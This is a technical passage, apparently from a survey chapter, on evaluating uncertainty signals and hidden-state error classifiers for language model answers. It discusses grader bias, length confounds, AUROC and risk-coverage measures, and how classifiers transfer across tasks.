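Eusebi and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Qwen2.5 72B, on five multiple-choice tasks. They measured the area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better. The classifier did better than the softmax probability in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task, and only slightly worse in the other four. The gain varied widely. For Qwen2.5 72B, the area fell from 0.256 to 0.088 when the model chose between document summaries, but only from 0.019 to 0.011 on reading comprehension, where the softmax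 probability already worked well.

Softmax probability needs no labels, so outperforming it doesn't show that a path holds more information than a hidden state. To make that comparison, Eusebi and colleagues trained a larger network on the hidden states of every layer, and they treat its performance as the upper limit on what a classifier could recover. The main argument for their method is that a person can interpret it. The method is untested on free-form answers, where the model may not make its choice at a single token.

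### How much the hidden states add

Comparing a trained classifier with an untrained score mixes the effects of two advantages, access to the hidden states and access to labels. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, come closer to separating them by training classifiers on information from four stages of the computation: the updates from the network's components, the hidden states those updates add up to, the token probabilities computed from the hidden states, and the meanings of answers sampled from those probabilities. Each stage after the first loses some of the information in the one before.

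Their starting point is a classifier that uses only the meanings of a greedy answer and 20 samples. They then add information from one earlier stage at a time. These are some of the AUROC values for predicting whether an answer is correct:

| Information given to the classifier | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, PopQA |
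|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.882 | 0.893 |
| Plus token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.894 | 0.899 |
| Plus hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.899 | 0.907 |
| Plus component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.900 | 0.913 |

Hidden states added 0.024 and 0.036 for Qwen but less than 0.01 for Llama. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, every stage added less than 0.01 for both models. These gains are far smaller than most of those in Orgad and colleagues' table. The two studies used different models, and Liang and colleagues' classifiers already had 20 samples, but the contrast suggests that much of an error classifier's usual advantage comes from having labels. A fair baseline would be a small classifier trained on the same labels and given only token probabilities and agreement among samples.

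The average also obscures that hidden states are most useful for detecting confident mistakes on open-ended questions, which the other signals tend to miss. When Liang and colleagues kept only the answers that Qwen had given with high probability, every classifier did worse, but the hidden states contributed more on the open-ended questions.

### Noisy labels

An error classifier learns whatever distinguishes the answers labelled wrong, including the grader's mistakes. Orgad and colleagues checked their string-matching grader by hand and found it accurate on every dataset except Natural Questions with documents. It marked some right answers there as wrong, so they used a language model to grade that dataset instead.

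Even a low rate of random grading mistakes lowers the measured AUROC. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are wrong and the grader flips 5% of all labels. Of every 1,000 answers, 190 wrong answers and 40 right ones are labelled wrong, so 17% of the answers labelled wrong are actually right. A classifier with a true AUROC of 0.90 would then have a measured AUROC of 0.83. If half of the answers were wrong, the same grader would lower it only to 0.86.

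Systematic grading mistakes do more harm than random ones because a classifier can learn them. If string matching tends to reject long answers that phrase the fact differently, the classifier can score well by predicting that long answers are wrong. This would also raise its test score, because the same grader labels the test set. A reasonable check is to mark a few hundred answers by hand and measure AUROC on those alone.

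### How many labels, and how many errors

A classifier needs fewer labels than the size of a hidden state might suggest. Cho and colleagues used distance from the two averages to classify Qwen2-7B-Instruct's answers on TruthfulQA, and reached an AUROC of 0.64 with 10 labelled answers, 0.83 with 50, 0.87 with 100 and 0.91 with 400. Logistic regression did equally well up to 100 labels and slightly worse after that. Both methods used eight directions chosen with the same labels.

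Half of those labelled answers were wrong, but good models rarely make errors that often. If a model is right 95% of the time, someone would have to label about 4,000 answers to find 200 errors. A training set for a stronger model therefore costs more to build, unless its questions are deliberately chosen to be hard. A classifier trained on hard questions, however, may not suit the easier ones that users ask.

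If only one answer in ten is wrong, a classifier can achieve a fairly low loss by predicting that every answer is right. To prevent this, Eusebi and colleagues use a loss that gives right and wrong answers the same total weight. They also split the data so that each part has the same error rate. The reweighted loss trains the classifier as if half of all answers were wrong, so its outputs overstate the chance of error when errors are rarer than that. With a true error rate of 10%, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a real chance of error of about 0.1. The ranking of answers is unaffected, but getting accurate probabilities requires adjusting the constant $b$ or recalibrating on data with the natural error rate.

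### Cues that stand in for error

A classifier can also reach a high AUROC by detecting something that merely accompanies errors in one dataset, such as failed answer extraction. If responses without a clear answer are usually wrong, a classifier can learn to recognise that the answer is missing. Orgad and colleagues therefore kept only questions for which extraction had worked.

Some of their highest scores may still reflect such cues. On tasks with a fixed list of answers, the hidden state at the answer token encodes which answer the model chose. If a model answers "neutral" too often on entailment questions, many of its errors will be "neutral" answers, and a classifier can find them by detecting that word. On Winobias, language models tend to make more mistakes when the right answer goes against a gender stereotype, so a classifier might learn to recognise those sentences. Computing AUROC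 separately for each answer or type of sentence would show how much of the score depends on these cues.

Cho and colleagues found that answer length had little effect in their tests on TruthfulQA. A classifier that used only length had an AUROC of 0.54, and balancing the lengths lowered their own classifier's performance by 1.3%. The effect of wording is harder to rule out. When they looked for interpretable features inside GPT-2, hedging and abstract language were associated with wrong answers, and names and numbers with right ones, though no single feature explained more than 6% of the variation.

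Their results on HaluEval, another set of right and wrong answers, look more suspicious. The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, scored 0.98 there but only 0.58 on school science questions and 0.55 on common-sense questions. The wrong answers in HaluEval are probably written in a recognisable way, because so small a model is unlikely to tell fact from fiction almost perfectly on one dataset and barely at all on two others.

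An easy control is to train a classifier on only the words of the question and answer, with no access to the model, and measure how much a classifier trained on hidden states improves on it. Another is to test on different data, where a cue from the training set may be absent or even reversed. Orgad and colleagues' classifiers lost most of their lead when tested this way.

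## Testing whether a signal finds errors

Papers sometimes report very different AUROC values for the same signal on the same questions, as they have for P(True) on TriviaQA. Part of the difference can come from the grader, the person or program that labels each answer right or wrong. A poor grader can make a weak signal look better than a strong one.

### How graders decide what is right

The simplest graders count shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in the answer and the reference answer. Recall is the length of this sequence divided by the number of words in the reference, precision is its length divided by the number of words in the answer, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If the reference is "Rome", the answer "The capital of Italy is Rome" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/6, so its F1 is 0.29. Many papers count an answer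 as right only if its F1 reaches 0.5, which would reject this correct answer.

Embedding graders turn the reference and the new answer into vectors and measure how similar the vectors are. BERTScore compares vectors for individual tokens, while SentenceBERT compares one vector for each whole text. A judge model is a language model that is given the question, the reference and the new answer, and outputs whether the two answers agree. AlignScore similarly uses a smaller model trained to check whether one text is consistent with another.

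*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared these graders with human labels. Qwen2.5 7B answered 450 questions in full sentences, and four people each labelled every answer. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Each range covers the comparisons with the four sets of human labels.

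| Grader | Cut-off | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | – | 0.83–0.86 |
| AlignScore | 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 |
| Judge model (Qwen2.5 72B) | – | 0.80–0.85 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.4 | 0.47–0.50 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 |
| BERTScore | 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.5 | 0 |

ROUGE-L F1 with a cut-off of 0.5 matches human judgements no better than chance, because almost every full-sentence answer scores below that. Lowering the cut-off helps, but the best value depends on the dataset and on how wordy the answers are. Word overlap should work better when answers are one or two words long, as most references are.

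ROUGE-L recall doesn't penalise long answers, but it accepts "Rome, Milan or Turin" as correct if any one of those cities is the right answer. Judge models take more computation. If one model both judges the answers and produces the signal, as could happen with P(True), its mistakes may affect both and make the signal look better than it is. Santilli and colleagues still recommend judge models if researchers check them against human labels on each new task.

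### When the grader and the signal share a bias

The random grading mistakes discussed earlier do not favour any signal. Let $a$ be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and $b$ the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the signal, the derivation by Santilli and colleagues simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC} - 0.5 = (a+b-1)\,(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

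Every signal moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, so with enough answers the better signal still comes first.

This protection disappears when the grader's mistakes depend on something that also affects the signal, such as length. Suppose that every reference is one word, every right answer contains it once, and the grader accepts only answers with a ROUGE-L F1 of at least 0.3. A right answer of $n$ words has an F1 of $2/(n+1)$, so the grader rejects any right answer longer than five words. Here are six invented answers with an invented signal, C.

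| Answer | Words | Truth | Grader's label | Signal C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | right | right | 0.2 |
| 2 | 4 | right | right | 0.4 |
| 3 | 9 | right | wrong | 0.1 |
| 4 | 12 | right | wrong | 0.3 |
| 5 | 3 | wrong | wrong | 0.6 |
| 6 | 10 | wrong | wrong | 0.7 |

When measured against the true labels, signal C has an AUROC of 1.0, and using word count as the signal gives 0.5, which is no better than chance. With the grader's labels, signal C falls to 0.625 and word count rises to 0.875, so word count wrongly appears to be the better signal.

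Santilli and colleagues found the same effect in real data when they tested Falcon 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and two versions of Mistral 7B on four question sets. Answer length was competitive with the uncertainty signals under most word-overlap and embedding graders, but came last when a judge model or AlignScore graded the answers. Sequence probability had a rank correlation of about −0.9 with length, so a grader biased toward short answers makes it look better at finding errors than it is.

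An error classifier trained on ROUGE-L labels apparently learned this bias, because its scores had an absolute correlation of about 0.7 with length. When the labels came from a judge model instead, the correlation was about zero.

### When length is real evidence

Length can also predict errors when the grading is sound, because models that reason before answering tend to write more when they get a question wrong. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested how much of each signal's AUROC came from length in *U-Space*. They sorted the responses into ten equal-sized bins by number of tokens, computed AUROC within each bin, and averaged the results. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small on questions covering mathematics, trivia and graduate-level subjects.

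| Signal | AUROC, all responses | AUROC within length bins |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| TokUR | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Average token entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.692 |

TokUR runs the model five times, four of them with slightly altered weights, but over all responses it beat a simple token count by only 0.01. Within the bins, it did much worse than average token entropy, which needs only one run. Braun and colleagues propose the U-Lens, which multiplies average token entropy by a measure of how closely the hidden state at the end of the reasoning matches directions associated with words of doubt. The U-Lens's lead needs confirmation from researchers who did not design it.

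The higher figures are as correct as the lower ones. A deployed system can count tokens with almost no extra computation, and it should use that count if long responses are wrong more often. The figures within bins show only whether a signal that takes more computation adds information beyond the count. Braun and colleagues also left out responses that hit the token limit, which are among the longest and which a deployed system would have to handle.

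### Hard questions and wrong answers

A signal can reach a high AUROC by recognising hard questions, even if it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the first question are right, and all ten get a certainty of 1. One response to the second is right, and all ten get a certainty of 0. AUROC is 0.9 across all 20 responses, but 0.5 within each question because the scores there are all tied.

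They then measured both abilities in five models, from the small Gemma 4 E4B to Qwen3 32B, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. One of their scores was the gap between the highest logit and the twentieth highest, averaged over the response. Its AUROC was 0.799 over all pairs of right and wrong responses, but only 0.583 over pairs from the same question. The overall AUROC barely reflects this weakness because about 99% of the pairs come from different questions.

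Part of the contrast comes from questions that a model always or never gets right. Zhou and colleagues also calculated how often the question with the higher accuracy had the higher average certainty. The result was 0.740 over all questions and 0.666 over questions with both right and wrong responses. The AUROC within questions, this time giving each question equal weight, was 0.615. For questions with both right and wrong responses, the 95% interval for the difference between the two measures included zero.

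A signal that recognises hard questions is useful for a system that gives one answer per question and sometimes abstains. Choosing the best of several answers to one question requires a signal that distinguishes between those answers. Semantic entropy and P(IK) cannot help with that choice because they give a single score to the whole question. Even for abstaining, an AUROC measured on a mixture of very easy and very hard questions may overstate how well the signal works for users whose questions are all about equally difficult.

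An interval should reflect the number of questions, because responses to the same question tend to succeed or fail together. Zhou and colleagues sampled more than 660,000 responses to only 258 questions, so they computed intervals by repeatedly drawing questions at random, each with all its responses, and recalculating the result. Over all questions, certainty was better at ranking questions than at ranking responses to the same question in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and score, but the interval for the difference excluded zero in only 34.

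### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC doesn't depend on the share of answers that are wrong, but the chance that a flagged answer is wrong does. Suppose a threshold flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If half of all answers are wrong, 89% of the flagged answers are wrong. If 2% of all answers are wrong, only 14% of the flagged answers are.

The area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC) depends on the share of answers that are wrong. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, recall is the share of wrong answers that the signal flags, and a random signal's PR-AUC is roughly the overall share of wrong answers. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) reports both AUROC and PR-AUC for claims in model-written biographies. GPT-4 labelled 20.5% of the claims in English biographies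 by Mistral 7B as unsupported, compared with 58.6% of those in Russian biographies by Vikhr 7B. For sequence probability, AUROC was 0.65 in English and 0.59 in Russian, while PR-AUC was 0.33 in English and 0.74 in Russian. PR-AUC was higher for the Russian claims because more of them were wrong, even though the signal ranked them less well.

AUROC also puts no extra weight on errors among the most certain answers, although those are the answers a cautious system would give. The next table ranks eight invented answers, two of them wrong, from most to least certain according to two invented signals, D and E. The risk columns show the selective risk at each point in the ranking.

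| Answers given | Next answer by D | Risk with D | Next answer by E | Risk with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0% | right | 0% |
| 2 | right | 0% | right | 0% |
| 3 | wrong | 33% | right | 0% |
| 4 | right | 25% | right | 0% |
| 5 | right | 20% | wrong | 20% |
| 6 | right | 17% | wrong | 33% |
| 7 | right | 14% | right | 29% |
| 8 | wrong | 25% | right | 25% |

Both signals rank eight of the twelve right–wrong pairs correctly, so each has an AUROC of 0.67. At 50% coverage, however, a quarter of the answers given using D are wrong, while none of those given using E are wrong.

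For a short list like this one, the *area under the risk–coverage curve* is the mean of the risk column:

$$\text{AURC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\text{wrong answers among the } k \text{ most certain}}{k}$$

This gives 0.168 for D and 0.134 for E. An early error raises the risk in every later row, so the measure penalises confident mistakes heavily. Because it is an average, E's lower score does not make E better at every coverage. A system that must answer seven of the eight questions would do better with D. When the required coverage is known, it is better to compare the risks at that coverage.

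Vashurin and colleagues use a related measure, the prediction–rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. In the example, a random order has an expected area of 0.25 and a perfect order 0.049. Signal D therefore scores (0.25 − 0.168)/(0.25 − 0.049) = 0.41, and signal E scores 0.58. The ratio also works with graded quality scores, so it doesn't need a cut-off between right and wrong.

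### What the LM-Polygraph benchmark found

LM-Polygraph is open-source software that computes many signals for the same model outputs. Vashurin and colleagues used it to compare 29 methods on question answering, translation, summarisation and fact-checking. Most of the models had between 6 and 13 billion parameters. The team also used GPT-4o-mini to test signals that need only text. The table shows prediction–rejection ratios for the base versions of Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, with outputs graded by AlignScore and grouped by number of characters.

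| Signal | 1–2 characters | 25–85 characters | 211–1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Deg | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | −0.05 | −0.23 | −0.03 |

Sequence probability worked better for very short outputs, and agreement among samples worked better for long ones. The type of task may also explain part of this difference, since many of the shortest outputs are multiple-choice letters and many of the longest are summaries or worked solutions. P(True) did no better than ordering the outputs at random. Vashurin and colleagues suggest this may be because the models were too small to evaluate their own answers.

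Claim-conditioned probability was the best method for individual claims in every language tested except Chinese. It checks whether the model's alternatives for each token would change the meaning of the claim. Its AUROC for Mistral 7B's English biographies was 0.74, compared with 0.65 for sequence probability.

Some of the benchmark's rankings changed with the grader. On summaries, a score based on how much the source text raises the summary's probability was far ahead under ROUGE-L but not under AlignScore. On translations, no signal clearly led under COMET, a model that rates translation quality, but agreement measures based on natural language inference clearly led under AlignScore. AlignScore's training includes natural language inference, so it may share some mistakes with those measures. This would be the same problem as a shared preference for short answers.

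### Imperfect proxies for truth

Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, argue that unstable results should be expected, because most uncertainty signals measure the model's behaviour and not whether its answer is true. They support this with a limit on AUROC. Let $I$ be the mutual information between signal and correctness, meaning how much the signal reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and let $p$ be the share of right answers. Then

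$$\left|\text{AUROC}-\tfrac12\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{I}{2p(1-p)}}$$

If half the answers are right and $I$ is 0.01 nats, AUROC must lie between 0.36 and 0.64. This limit applies to any score, including the output of an error classifier. Srey and colleagues also construct a hypothetical model whose right and wrong answers have almost identical token entropies, so entropy is nearly useless for finding its errors. This proves that entropy isn't guaranteed to find errors, but it doesn't show how often real models behave this way.

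In these experiments, the same signal's AUROC varied widely across models and datasets. Sequence probability scored 0.738 with Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA but 0.330 with the same model on PopQA, where it scored 0.874 with Ministral 8B. CoE-C, which is computed from hidden states, scored 0.746 with Qwen3 4B on PopQA but only 0.175 with Gemma 2 9B.

Srey and colleagues trained a small network on labelled answers to convert each raw score into the probability that the answer is right, and CoE-C's AUROC with Gemma rose to 0.822. Reversing the score would have given 0.825, but a researcher who reverses it after seeing the test results is using the test labels to improve the signal.

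Some of the low values may come from the implementation. Semantic entropy scored between 0.37 and 0.61 in nine combinations of model and dataset, but Ou and colleagues measured 0.70 to 0.86 on TriviaQA with other small models. Such a large gap is a reason to check the code, the sampling and the grader before concluding that the method fails.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. **Score the same answers with every signal.** If one method drops answers it can't process, report how many, and what happens when they count as abstentions.
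2. **Use the same grader throughout.** Check a few hundred of its labels by hand, separately for short and long answers, and avoid using the model that produces the signal as the judge.
3. **Control for length.** Include the number of tokens as a baseline, and report results within length bins beside the overall results.
4. **Fix the pooling before testing.** Decide whether to take the minimum, maximum or mean of the token scores on separate labelled answers, and give the baselines the same chance to be tuned.
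5. **Fix the sign before testing.** On 100 test answers, half of them wrong, picking the better sign afterwards gives a useless signal an average AUROC of about 0.55.
6. **Match the measure to the job.** Report AUROC within questions if the signal will choose between answers, and selective risk at the intended coverage if it will decide when to abstain.
7. **Report an interval for the difference between two signals.** Resample whole questions, using the same questions for both signals each time.

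A result that passes these checks is credible for the kind of questions in the test, but the signal still needs a separate test on datasets that were not used to develop it.

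## What still works on a new task

A person who develops a signal on trivia questions and then uses it on medical questions hopes that four things will carry over:

- the *recipe*, the steps for computing the signal, including any training
- the *direction*, so that a higher value still points to an error
- the *ranking*, so that the signal still separates wrong answers from right ones
- the *threshold*, so that the old cut-off still accepts and rejects sensible shares of answers

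A signal's ability to separate correct from incorrect answers, its direction, its threshold, and the recipe for training it can each fail on a new task while others still work. An AUROC of 0.15 on the new task means the signal still separates the answers well, but in the wrong direction. The threshold can fail even if AUROC doesn't change. If AUROC is 0.50, neither reversing the signal nor changing the threshold will help, but using the same recipe to train a new classifier on answers from the new task may still work.

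### Nine datasets and one model

Spilled energy compares a token's logit with the log-sum-exp at the next step. Minut and colleagues designed it partly to avoid training a classifier for every task. They compared it with the classifiers of Orgad and colleagues, who trained one on each of nine datasets and tested each on all nine. The table shows AUROC for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The third column, calculated from the published matrix, is the average over the eight classifiers trained on other datasets.

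| Test dataset | Classifier trained on the same dataset | Classifiers trained on other datasets | Spilled energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.606 | 0.871 |
| HotpotQA | 0.83 | 0.645 | 0.860 |
| HotpotQA-WC | 0.76 | 0.569 | 0.930 |
| Movies | 0.82 | 0.645 | 0.893 |
| Math | 0.95 | 0.630 | 0.656 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 0.91 | 0.568 | 0.740 |
| Winobias | 0.93 | 0.641 | 0.607 |
| Winogrande | 0.78 | 0.555 | 0.551 |
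| IMDB | 0.96 | 0.665 | 0.477 |
| Average | 0.864 | 0.614 | 0.732 |

The classifiers score 25 points lower on average when tested on a dataset they weren't trained on. Minut and colleagues report an average of 0.642, but this includes the nine same-dataset results, so it slightly understates the drop.

When classifiers were tested on datasets they had not been trained on, spilled energy had the higher AUROC in 51 of 72 classifier-dataset pairings. On four datasets, all of them factual questions, it also beat the classifier trained on that same dataset, with a 17-point lead on HotpotQA-WC. It was close to chance on Winogrande and IMDB, and on IMDB all eight classifiers trained on other datasets beat it.

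The results are similar for the other three models, the base version of Llama-3 8B and both versions of Mistral 7B. The classifiers average between 0.84 and 0.87 on their own datasets and between 0.59 and 0.63 on the others. Spilled energy averages between 0.69 and 0.77.

This comparison favours spilled energy in one respect, because Minut and colleagues chose the minimum over the answer tokens after trying several options on these same nine benchmarks. Someone using a new dataset would have to assume that the minimum is still the right choice.

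The averages also hide large differences between pairs of datasets. A classifier trained on TriviaQA reached an AUROC of 0.83 on Math, but one trained on Math reached only 0.58 on TriviaQA. Fifteen of the 72 transfers scored at least 0.70, while 25 scored 0.55 or below. Similar subject matter doesn't fully explain these differences, since classifiers trained on pronoun resolution (Winogrande) and on entailment (MNLI) both reached 0.81 on film reviews.

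Across all four models, none of the 288 transfer results in the matrix is below 0.50, although many are only just above it. If those classifiers were near chance, some should have scored slightly below 0.50. One explanation is that the evaluation reversed any score below 0.50. In that case, the true transfer results would be worse than reported, and the matrix could not show how often a classifier does worse than chance on a new task.

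### When a training-free score needs labels

Marginal energy can rank answers in the wrong direction. On IMDB, its AUROC was 0.144 using the lowest value among the answer tokens and 0.856 using the highest, probably because the two options amount to the same number read in opposite directions.

This may be because the words "positive" and "negative" typically have different logits. The energy would then partly reflect which word the model chose, so whether low energy correlates with errors would depend on which word the model overuses.

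With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, marginal energy has an average AUROC of 0.629 across the nine datasets when always using the minimum and 0.657 when always using the maximum. Choosing the better of the two for each dataset would raise the average to 0.787, above spilled energy's 0.732, but making that choice requires labelled answers.

Checking a signal's direction takes far fewer labels than training a classifier. If a signal's true AUROC on the new task is 0.65, the measured AUROC will fall below 0.50 roughly one time in nine with ten right and ten wrong answers, and less than 1% of the time with 50 of each. A stronger signal needs fewer labels, and the direction of a weaker one hardly matters.

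### Two larger studies of transfer

Two studies from 2026 trained many classifiers under matched conditions to find out what helps them transfer. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues trained more than 2,000 classifiers on 1,800 examples each, varying how much the training data differed from the test data. They mainly used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They tested the classifiers on short answers from SciQ (science questions), TriviaQA and CoQA (questions in a conversation), and on long answers from PubMedQA (medical research questions) and two sets of news summaries.

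The table gives prediction–rejection ratios (0 is random, 1 is perfect) for Llama, averaged over the three short-answer datasets. The answers were graded with AlignScore. The classifier is a small neural network of the kind Azaria and Mitchell used, and its input is the hidden states averaged over the response.

| Training data | Classifier, middle layer | Classifier, final layer | Sequence probability |
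|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Many other datasets, both tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

Sequence probability needs no training, so its score is the same whatever data the trained methods learned from. Stacey and colleagues tested eleven trained methods, some of which also used sequence probability. On short answers, only one of them beat sequence probability alone in any transfer setting, and only by 0.59 to 0.57. None did with Gemma, where sequence probability scored 0.64.

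Varied training data may help more than data that closely matches the task. Training on several datasets from a different task gave better results than training on a single dataset from the same task (0.35 versus 0.26 with Llama, and 0.30 versus 0.11 with Gemma). The Llama gap could be noise, because each figure in the main results comes from one training run. When Stacey and colleagues repeated one different-task test five times on a smaller set of three datasets, the average fell from 0.30 to 0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

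The second study, *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compares 19 kinds of input to a classifier, from full hidden states to single numbers, on seven datasets in three formats: short answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. Each dataset supplied about 1,000 answers, 80% of them for training. Testing a classifier on another dataset is a mild shift if the format stays the same and a larger one if the format changes.

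### Layers, tokens and features

Many of the choices that decide whether a classifier transfers make little difference on the dataset it was trained on, so testing on that dataset will not reveal a bad choice. Stacey and colleagues compared layers on three datasets, averaging over Llama and Gemma. On the training dataset, a middle layer scored 0.58 and the final layer 0.52, but on a different task they scored 0.25 and −0.05. Middle layers had the same advantage in five of six models. The exception was the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 3B, where later layers did better.

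The choice of token follows the same pattern. On the training dataset, reading only the last token of the response worked about as well as averaging over the whole response (0.57 against 0.58). On a different task, the last token scored 0.09, a randomly chosen response token 0.20, and the average 0.25. The comparison leaves out the exact answer tokens, which gave the best same-dataset results in tests by Orgad and colleagues. It is not yet known whether they also transfer better than an average over the response.

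Attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, were nearly as good as middle-layer hidden states on the training dataset and after a mild shift. On a different task, their score fell to 0.13, about half that of the hidden states.

Srey and colleagues found an even sharper contrast between features. These are AUROC values for Qwen3 8B:

| Input to the classifier | Another dataset, same format | Another format |
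|---|---|---|
| Share of attention on the question | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Hidden state, averaged over layers and tokens | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Hidden state, final layer and last token | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Internal variance | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.639 | 0.588 |
| Highest token probability | 0.585 | 0.571 |

The best input after a mild shift was close to chance after a larger one. Internal variance lost the least, dropping less than 2 points between the two columns. It consists of three numbers: how much the hidden states in different layers differ in direction, how spread out they are, and the average token entropy. However, it scored lower on the training dataset, where its AUROC averaged 0.756 across all five models and seven datasets, compared with 0.828 for the averaged hidden state.

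This is probably largely because a classifier trained on the thousands of numbers in a hidden state can learn many cues that accompany errors in only one dataset, while three summary numbers contain far fewer. But parts of the result may be specific to the model. When Srey and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma 3 12B, the compact features again kept more of their performance than hidden states, but the order of the individual features changed substantially.

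Compact features can also fail in their own way, because a linear classifier given a single number can learn only whether high or low values mean error and where to put the cut-off. The direction it learns on one dataset may be wrong for another. Srey and colleagues found that classifiers trained on different datasets ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders. A classifier can even do better on a new dataset than on its own if it happened to learn the direction that suits the new one. Averaging over such cases gives a figure near 0.50 even if the feature separates right from wrong answers well in each case.

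The two studies disagree about how the choice of classifier affects transfer. Srey and colleagues found that larger networks generally transferred worse than linear classifiers. Stacey and colleagues found little difference between most designs, except that linear classifiers could be much less robust, depending on how they were trained. Their results may differ because of the features or the training procedure. Neither result gives a strong reason to use anything more complicated than a small network.

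### More labels from the old task

Extra labels help most on the dataset they come from. Srey and colleagues tested this by having Qwen3 8B write about people, books, cities and other subjects, then splitting the text into factual claims. They trained linear classifiers on claims from one set of biographies and tested them on that set and on eight others.

| Labelled claims used in training | Same set of biographies | Average over eight other sets |
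|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.648 | 0.581 |
| 128 | 0.724 | 0.608 |
| 256 | 0.782 | 0.620 |

Going from 64 labels to 256 added 13 points on the original biographies but only 4 elsewhere. Stacey and colleagues report similar findings after doubling or quadrupling their 1,800 examples. With a fixed labelling budget, it is better to label answers from the new task, or at least from a wider range of old tasks.

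The method for training the classifier works on a new task if the classifier is retrained on data from that task. When Stacey and colleagues plotted the hidden states for TriviaQA, right and wrong answers separated along directions learned from TriviaQA but largely overlapped along directions learned from a different task. Linear classifiers trained separately on each kind of data still worked, so the hidden states contained information about errors in both cases, but in different directions.

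### Is there one direction for truth?

These results bear on a dispute about whether a single direction in hidden states separates true from false on every task. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) argues against such a direction. Its linear classifiers for different tasks had little in common, and when trained to use only a few numbers in the hidden state, they used almost entirely different ones.

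*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) describes a classifier trained on more than 40 datasets. Adding more varied datasets improved its results on unfamiliar tasks more than adding more examples did. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that some directions hold across many subjects and others in only one.

Some simple geometry shows how both sides could be right. Suppose that on each task the right and wrong answers form two round clouds of equal spread, with their centres $d$ spreads apart. A classifier whose direction is at an angle $\theta$ to the best one for the task has

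$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\cos\theta}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At 90 degrees the result is 0.50, and beyond that the classifier points the wrong way. The average fall from 0.864 to 0.614 in the nine-dataset matrix corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees, so directions learned from two different datasets would look almost unrelated.

Now suppose that each task's direction combines a shared part with a part specific to that task, and that the directions for any two tasks are 75 degrees apart. Averaging the directions from several datasets cancels much of what is specific to each. With eight datasets, the expected AUROC on a new task rises from 0.61 to 0.69, and with 40 it reaches 0.71. Adding more datasets barely helps after that, because the shared part doesn't contain what is specific to the new task. Real hidden states are not spread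 equally in all directions, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they fit the evidence that training on varied datasets helps and that a classifier trained on the task itself does even better.

A direction can also look general because the tests are too alike. Stacey and colleagues surveyed earlier papers on transfer and found that 54% tested only one kind of shift and 46% left out a strong untrained baseline. Reports of good transfer often came from artificially generated test data. They also cite Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), who found that classifiers failed on sentences containing negations. A classifier that learned which words usually go together, rather than whether a sentence is true, may handle "Rome is the capital of Italy" but fail on "Milan is not the capital of Italy".

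### Falling back on an untrained signal

Since sequence probability still works on short answers where classifiers don't, Stacey and colleagues tried combining the two. Their method measures how far a new answer's hidden state lies from those of the training answers and finds the share $R$ of training answers that lie closer in. It then takes a weighted average of the ranks that the two signals give the answer. Sequence probability gets a weight of $R + 0.5$ when $R$ is at most 0.5, and a weight of 1 otherwise. The method therefore ignores the classifier for any answer farther out than half the training data.

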